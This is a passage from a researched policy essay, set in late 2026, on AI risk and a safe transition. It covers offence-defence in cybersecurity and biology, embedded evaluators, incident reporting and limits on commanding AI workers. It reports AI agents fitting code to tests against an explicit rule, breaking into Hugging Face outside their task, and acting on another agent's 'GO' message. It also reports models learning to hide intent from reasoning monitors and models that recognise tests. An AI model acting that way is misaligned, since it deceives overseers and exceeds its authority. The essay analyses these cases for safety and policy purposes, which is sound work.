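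Unlike experiments, incidents have no comparison group, their records are incomplete, and the company involved usually decides what outsiders can see. But they show that misbehaviour also occurs outside artificial settings. Neither experiments nor incidents have yet shown an AI system secretly pursuing one aim across many different situations, as the later steps of Cotra's story require. Uuk and colleagues left out cases in which people hand over control voluntarily, so their review does not cover gradual disempowerment.

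### What trustworthy behaviour would look like

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, January 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a standard for judging these results. He thinks alignment should mean "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. By this standard, an AI system should follow its written specification exactly where the specification is clear, and otherwise do what ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. It should also keep to the rules when someone sends it misleading or hostile messages.

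Barak prefers this to giving AI a few grand principles because a system that reasons from principles might decide that a benevolent AI dictatorship is best for everyone. He accepts that strict rule-following can sometimes lead to worse decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a missile warning was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. An AI system that always followed the rules would have reported it. Barak's standard also does not settle who writes the specification, which matters a great deal if the writer is a would-be dictator.

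In the failures of 2026, agents did not meet the easiest part of this standard. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against fitting code to the tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were acting outside their task, so neither group faced a subtle question of interpretation. The agent that went ahead when another agent sent "GO" also failed the requirement to withstand misleading messages. Keeping to the rules would have helped more than better ethical judgement.

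Barak wrote that nobody yet knew how to make such compliance as reliable as a given task requires. He compared the problem to aviation, where about one commercial flight in 16 million ends in a fatal accident. Airlines took decades to reach that rate, and they had one clear outcome to measure, whereas AI systems can fail in as many ways as people can use them.

He also considers detection more important than prevention, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules would probably have stopped the July attack. But the monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they intend, and the study by Baker and colleagues showed that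 models can learn to stop doing so when developers penalise what the monitor finds.

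## Whether defenders keep pace with attackers: the evidence so far

Nobody asked the agents that broke into Hugging Face to do it. Criminals and governments can use the same skills against targets they choose, and companies can use them to find and fix their own weaknesses first. The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several ways to measure the balance between attackers and defenders: how tempting it is to attack, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, AI could make break-ins ten times as common while better backups made each one much less harmful.

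### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that the balance between attackers and defenders can shift when both invest more, even if neither outspends the other. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides spend little and defenders when both spend a lot.

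Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not repaired:

usable flaws = 100 × share attackers find × (1 − share defenders find and repair)

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
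| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders repair everything they find, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. If they repair only half, better tools help attackers at every stage. A single usable flaw may be enough for a break-in, so defenders have to get very close to the bottom of the middle column before they are safe.

In practice, attackers and defenders who use similar AI models tend to find the same flaws. This helps whichever side searches first, which is the best reason to give defenders a new model early.

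The balance does not always turn in the defenders' favour. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker.

### The UK's hardest network test

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its strongest evidence yet of what AI can do as an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

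The models received a goal and no further guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

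- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked any security fixes issued since the start of September.

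The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI notes that the model might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering it.

Because nobody was defending the network, the test measured only how well AI can attack. The result still supports the people who worry most about misuse, since the attack needed no expert and cost $168. A budget of $1 million would pay for about 6,000 such runs. The result also makes it more plausible that AI copies could break into other people's servers and run there, which is one step in Karnofsky's scenario. But a company can attack its own network for $168 as easily as a criminal can, and it has the advantage of knowing where its machines are.

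AI's hacking ability improved very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could do with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models then exceeded the trend.

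Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits. It compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which targets are safe from AI.

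OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It delayed the release, and within days it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had found that leading models often refused to help them. Safeguards therefore hinder defenders, who have to ask much the same questions as attackers.

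### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Anthropic had already given selected defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that began in April 2026. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic (2026) said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

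Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found the first 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6 percent. If the rest were equally reliable, about 2,200 of the 23,019 were false alarms, and identifying them requires someone to read every report.

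Repairs were much slower. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and could confirm repairs for 97. That is 6 percent, far below the one half at which better tools stop helping defenders in the example above. But some maintainers had probably had the reports for only a few days by then. Large companies with paid staff could move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws from the project in a single version of Firefox.

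Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that the limit on software security had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join and began to shift its support towards repairing flaws and getting the repaired software to users.

Repairs have since sped up. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than 1,000 security fixes in the previous month. Martin (2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of security flaws (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

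These repairs strengthen the case for Toner's adaptation buffer, although no public count shows how many organisations have installed them.

It is also unclear how much of this depended on Mythos Preview. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that releasing it caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a large, real jump in building exploits, which are working ways to use a flaw. This jump put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain, because companies had also started spending far more on the search, and that spending might explain the surge in discoveries as much as the model does.

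On its own, that combination favours attackers, who need exploits more than defenders do. Exploits also help defenders somewhat, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and shows which repairs are urgent. But if spending explains most of the discoveries, defenders could have found many of these flaws years earlier with tools they already had.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks with AI agents. It attributed the rise to software that lets AI agents run an attack, cheap open models, and illegally resold access to closed models. Security professionals originally built the software to test their clients' defences. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but exploited no new kinds of weakness. It judged that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything"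 it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC's statements from early and late November are compatible. The first was about the many flaws that AI had newly uncovered, which attackers did not yet seem to be using much more than before. The later rise came mainly from old weaknesses, such as a forgotten key that gives access to a company's data. Someone might once have left such a key exposed for years without consequences, but an AI agent can now do the tedious search for it in minutes. Repairing thousands of obscure flaws in Linux doesn't fix this kind of weakness.

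On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure, governments and police forces around the world since at least October. The FBI named no victims or culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

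The FBI called these attacks "SI-enabled", for "super intelligence", because an executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The attacks required nothing close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The NCSC found that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get.

These attacks support the misuse view's claim that attacks increase when skills become easier to acquire. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ordinary defences work against AI, at least for organisations that have them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. Most criminals want money, and a group that wants a ransom has no reason to destroy the power grid. The rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence of how many people would use easily acquired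 skills to cause a catastrophe, which is the most uncertain number in the misuse argument.

The attacks may also become harder to stop. So far, agents have been easy to detect because they generate so much activity on a network, but the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Defenders cannot simply answer every automated attack with an automated defence. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports two reasons that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, gave in September. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because it either gets in or doesn't, but a defender's AI seldom gets one, because a quiet week may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

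Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, but a defensive agent that installs a faulty update on a hospital's systems may cause the same disruption as the attack the update was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the defence to human speed.

This applies most to actions that are hard to reverse. Disconnecting one suspicious laptop for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false. The FBI accordingly recommends containing attacks automatically but having a person approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Defenders can also use AI freely to find flaws in a program before release, because they can test repairs on a copy. AI probably favours attackers most on live systems that are hard to copy, update or switch off,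 such as those in many hospitals, factories and power stations.

### The transition and the long run in software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a transition period in which people are applying capable AI to decades of old software. The backlog of unfixed flaws in that software makes defenders' prospects look worse now than they might be in the long run. Once someone fixes an old flaw and users install the fix, the flaw is gone for good, and a single fix can protect a billion devices.

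*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness about software tends to help defenders for a similar reason. Flaws in widely used code are hard to keep secret, and publishing them prompts programmers to fix them. An army gains less by publishing the location of its minefields, because outsiders can teach it little about them.

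But programmers keep writing new software, so the number of flaws will not fall to zero. After the backlog is gone, a simple rule gives the number open to attack at any time:

open flaws = new flaws a month × months until users install the repair

If a program gains ten flaws a month and users install repairs after two weeks, about five are open at any time. If they take six months, 60 are open. AI can reduce the number of new flaws by checking code before release, though it may also increase it by making careless code easier to produce. The repair delay depends largely on budgets, staff and old equipment, so some organisations may never leave the transition. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defence.

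Each stronger model can also find flaws that the last one missed. A company that tested its network with GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer might have thought the network was safe, but GPT-6 Astra could have found flaws in it a few months later. While models improve this quickly, defenders have to repeat the work with every generation, and they need access to each new model before attackers get one like it. If progress stopped at human level, defenders would have a much better chance of reaching the point where further searching finds almost nothing. A long period without superintelligence is therefore probably good for software defence, even though its first years may be bad.

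### How much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

Biological attacks could be far worse than software attacks, so it matters whether AI gives untrained people real laboratory skills. Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. On the main measure, chosen in advance, 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

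Only about nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold gain in success, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold gain from the models of that time, but it can't rule out a doubling.

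The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks that involved writing code. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

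The difference between the studies suggests that AI already supplies much of the knowledge but little of the physical skill. A novice may get a correct answer and still be unable to tell whether cells look healthy. Novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. In the computer study, AI alone often did better than the novices who used it. AI's high scores on written biology tests therefore exaggerate the danger from a novice, though they may be a better guide to how much a trained biologist could gain.

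For now, the laboratory trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which is that they expect physical obstacles to slow harmful uses of AI as well as good ones. It also gives governments a reason to concentrate on materials and equipment. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Better models might help a novice with more of the practical work, for instance from photographs of an experiment.

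### Why biological defence is slower

A new vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software patch does. It has to be tested and manufactured, and people have to be willing to take it. AI can speed up only some of these steps.

An outbreak that starts with 100 infected people and doubles every week would infect about 2 million people in 100 days if nothing slowed it. Even if a vaccine were ready by then, much sooner than the first COVID vaccines were, most of the world would still be waiting for a dose. Masks, clean air and early detection can slow an outbreak before anyone has developed a vaccine, so they partly serve the purpose in biology that quick repairs serve in software.

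Having the stronger AI may help defenders less in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that even a very good model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Software defenders who get the best model a few months early can use it to fix the flaws that later models would find, but with the same head start, biological defenders might learn which threats to expect and still have no treatment for them.

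The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. This is thin evidence, and natural pandemics show that defence is slow but not that attackers can easily make something worse. But the reason for optimism about software is that defenders can eventually find and fix enough flaws to leave attackers little to use, and biology has no obvious equivalent. Halting AI at human level would give people time to build vaccine factories and improve ventilation, but it would not by itself give defenders the advantage.

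## What a safe transition would require and how much of it exists

Faster software repairs and cleaner air would limit what attackers can do with AI, but they would not stop an AI system from pursuing its own aims, a president from replacing the army with machines, or a company from hiding an accident. Karnofsky's 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* lists four kinds of work that would help against misaligned AI. He calls the list a playbook rather than a plan because not every part has to succeed. Some success with any part helps a little, and great success with one might make up for failures elsewhere.

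| Part | Some success | Great success | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | More accurate training rewards, or one convincing demonstration of an AI that hides its aims | A cheap method that still works far beyond human level | AI may pass human level before aligned systems can help |
| Standards and monitoring | Companies move more carefully, even if the standard is voluntary and easy to game | Governments copy the standard and enforce it, including abroad | Careless companies overtake careful ones |
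| A careful, successful company | It pays for safety research and sets an example | It uses a lead of several months to put human-level AI to work on safety | Outsiders can hardly tell whether its leaders will stay careful |
| Information security | Theft becomes slow and unreliable, even for a state | A secure environment holds even misaligned AI well above human level, which he considers far-fetched | Some people think determined thieves will always get in |

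Karnofsky imagined that standards would develop in stages. A few companies would first adopt a rough voluntary rule, such as not deploying a model that can copy itself and survive on its own until outsiders have tested the company's security. Auditors would gain experience, and governments would then hire them and turn the rule into law. Auditors existed by December 2026, but most such rules had not become law.

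He discloses a conflict of interest in his case for a careful company, since his wife is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He expected such a company to speed up AI only slightly as long as it released nothing more advanced than its rivals had. Anthropic did not meet that condition with Claude Mythos Preview, though at first it gave the model only to selected defenders.

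The essay deals only with misaligned AI, so it leaves out the loss of jobs to AI that works as intended. It also leaves out misuse by the people an AI system obeys, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the "bad principal problem". The playbook does little about an amateur with an open-weight model, who has no need to steal anything. With these dangers added, the list of requirements is longer:

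| Failure | What would prevent or limit it |
|---|---|
| AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them | Training, monitoring and access limits that people test again on each new model |
| Thieves copy dangerous models | Security strong enough for the attackers who want them |
| Companies miss or hide problems | Inspectors with a right of access, and prompt incident reports |
| Competitors cut corners | Rules that bind all of them |
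| Attackers get expert skills anyway | Defences that work whichever model the attackers use |
| A few people command obedient AI workers | Consent from several people for sensitive orders, and records that outsiders can read |
| People's work loses its value | Income and political rights that do not depend on work |
| Progress outruns these measures | A way to slow it down |

### Alignment and security

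Alignment researchers at Anthropic propose applying many largely independent safeguards to AI of roughly human-expert ability. They would provoke a model to see how it misbehaves, examine its internal workings, and monitor it closely after release. They believe that, even without new breakthroughs, this could remove almost all the risk of unknowingly deploying a misaligned system where it can do severe harm.

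If five defences each miss 20 percent of dangerous acts and fail independently, together they would miss 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. But if 2 percent of dangerous acts exploit a weakness that all five share, together they would miss at least one in 50. The defences may share such a weakness if the model can recognise tests, because it could then behave well in all of them.

Most of these defences already exist in some form, but nobody has shown that they fail independently of one another. Companies also do not always leave them on, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

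*Safeguarding the Safeguards* adds a commercial difficulty, the "dangerous valley". Alignment research may make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but still too dangerous for society, because other people bear part of the harm. More alignment research could therefore make things worse at first, unless liability or regulation gave the developer a reason to wait.

Security seems further behind, and outsiders still cannot tell which attackers a developer could keep out.

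### Inspectors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and testing a finished model cannot reveal these.

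METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

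METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which began before that announcement, gave the company more control over what was published. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it used this right to redact most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

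The effort was also small. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff time equalled about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, or roughly half a working year for one person. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Anthropic published its terms a month later, but they do not resolve the last objection.

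Gyges is right that METR has little power, but weak inspectors can still find problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's security and agent-monitoring systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes narrower access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

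| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |
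| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That ban leaves a serious gap, because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

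Apollo faces a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain these limits on what it can publish as essential to the agreement.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors need these conversations because employees can point out what the assessors have overlooked. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,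 and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

An assessor's independence is also uncertain when the company it assesses could buy it, because the assessor then has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Inspectors chiefly lack a legal right of entry that a company cannot withdraw, and a regulator who can act on what they find. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have both. Money is a smaller obstacle. If governments placed 50 inspectors in each of ten companies at $500,000 a person, they would spend $250 million a year, which is less than 2 percent of the price of the chips OpenAI had for running its models in late 2025, at about $30,000 a chip.

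### Which public rules bind anyone

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but the EU has postponed an important part of it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight, until December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include AI used in hiring, policing and the courts. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in 2025, and a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people took effect on December 2, 2026. The Act doesn't apply to purely military AI, so it offers little protection against a coup that relies on armed machines.

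In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is relying on powers it already had. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can force a company to provide information but not to make its models safer. The FTC can also act against deceptive practices, so it might punish a company that advertises a safeguard and secretly drops it, though companies could respond by promising less.

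The November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is not binding. Six countries signed it: France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands (Nichols 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised ways to shut systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

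The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). This matters because, as the signatories accept, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and most leading developers work in the two countries whose governments did not sign.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global AI framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot require any country to do so. Even if governments met his deadline, they would still need time to put the framework into effect, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

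The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is also a promise. So the binding measures of late 2026 mostly concern particular uses of AI and information companies must provide. The promises cover more of the dangers in the table, but companies and governments can abandon them.

### Reporting incidents

Todd warns in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that leading companies have no duty to tell the government what their models can do, so one or two could start automating AI research in secret and get far ahead. He suggests legal reporting duties and a standards body, independent of the companies, that would test the latest models and publish the results.

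Some laws do require developers to report accidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical incidents to the state. But as passed, the California law counts a loss of control as critical only if it kills or injures somebody, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

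A better rule would cover break-ins, near misses and repeats of known failures, and would require companies to warn the people affected. It would also have to require companies to monitor for incidents, because if the reporting deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, a company that searches less has less to report.

Companies also need a reason to be honest. A company that publishes 19 cases, as OpenAI did, gets worse headlines than one that publishes none. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system that reduces this problem. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI has no equivalent on that scale. One would need limits, because a company should not escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

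### Income and influence that do not depend on work

Rich countries already support people who lose their jobs, but they pay for much of that support by taxing wages. If AI replaces a large part of the workforce, more people will need help while wage taxes will bring in less money.

A general payment of $12,000 a year to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year, a tenth of a $30 trillion economy. A government could pay for this from taxes on AI companies or from a public fund. With a return of 4 percent a year, the fund would need $75 trillion, or $300,000 for each adult. Norway has saved about that much per citizen, but it had decades of oil income and a small population.

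O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a smaller first step in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would commit in advance to give away a share of their profits if those profits reached about 1 percent of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year. Companies may be more willing to commit now, when the promise costs them almost nothing, than after the profits arrive. But the commitment would not help if AI put many people out of work while its gains went to thousands of smaller companies.

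Alaska shows how insecure a public dividend can be. The state has paid residents a share of the returns on its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against him at the next election, but people with no other income and little political power would have less protection.

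Income alone therefore does not meet the requirement, because people also need to be able to change the decisions that affect them. European data-protection law gives them some protection against important decisions that software makes on its own, and the postponed duties in the AI Act would require human oversight in several areas of government. Such oversight preserves people's influence only if the overseers have enough time and authority. For example, an official who approves 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 2.4 minutes for each.

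### Limits on commanding AI workers

No general law limits how many AI agents one person may command. Duties under the EU AI Act depend on a system's purpose and how much computing was used to train it, so a company may have the same duties whether it runs ten copies of a model or ten million.

A government could count chips instead of copies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one H100 supports about 15 digital workers, so a company with 10,000 of them could command about 150,000 workers. The government could require anyone with more chips than that to register and adopt the safeguards against coups described earlier, such as having several people approve sensitive orders. Like Aguirre's cap on computing, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved.

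Rules for governments matter even more, because governments command armies. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so that a president cannot keep an army indefinitely without Congress's consent. A legislature could likewise make the government's authority to run large numbers of AI agents expire unless legislators vote to renew it. This would work only if someone outside the leader's control could switch the agents off.

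Inspectors embedded in companies could check whether an executive can give models secret instructions. None of OpenAI's four assessments has this as its stated purpose. They examine whether models might work against OpenAI, but guarding against a coup also requires checking whether OpenAI's leaders might misuse the models.

### Where the requirements conflict

**Secrecy and inspection.** Every inspector is another person who could leak a dangerous method. METR sorts information into six levels, according to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake in the assessment.

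Redaction creates the same difficulty for the public. Anthropic has legitimate safety reasons as well as commercial ones for keeping its methods from other developers, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. One remedy is to give the full report to someone who can keep it confidential and act on it. For example, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public regulator would be a better recipient because it has no stake in the company.

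Publishing a model's weights lets anyone examine it without the developer's permission, which avoids many of the problems with embedded inspectors. But it also gives attackers the model, so the earlier compromise of giving access only to chosen institutions applies here too.

**Speed and checking.** Apollo's assessment will take four months. If Anthropic's recent pace were typical, AI would improve as much in those four months as it once did in eight. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would end before an assessment that long was finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than even Transluce's six-week pilot. Inspectors could work faster with AI's help, but then they would have to trust the kind of system they are inspecting. Without that help, companies have to wait longer or inspectors have to check less.

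### What would have to last if superintelligence never comes

Some of these requirements would become less pressing if AI stayed near human level. A developer would gain less by guarding its newest model, because rivals and open-weight developers would eventually match it. Nobody would need a way to slow progress if it had stopped for technical reasons, but if only a treaty were preventing it, governments would have to enforce that treaty for as long as they wanted the limit to last.

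Alignment would become easier in one respect, since researchers could study similar systems for decades without stronger systems making their results out of date. They would still have to check models that people retrained or put to new uses. Defences against pathogens would also remain necessary, because the skills to make pathogens would not disappear.

The measures that protect income, political influence and control over armed AI would have to last longest. If people's work never regained its value, they could not use it to win back lost rights. Even a safeguard with only a 1 percent chance of failing each year has about a 5 percent chance of failing within five years, 39 percent within 50 and 63 percent within 100. People therefore need several safeguards and a way to repair each one after it fails.

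A safe transition also needs the right defaults for when nobody acts. A pledge by today's executives ends when they leave or change their minds, and a six-week pilot ends unless someone extends it. In a permanent system, the power to command large numbers of AI workers should expire unless a legislature renews it. Inspectors' access and people's incomes should continue unless a legislature openly votes to end them.
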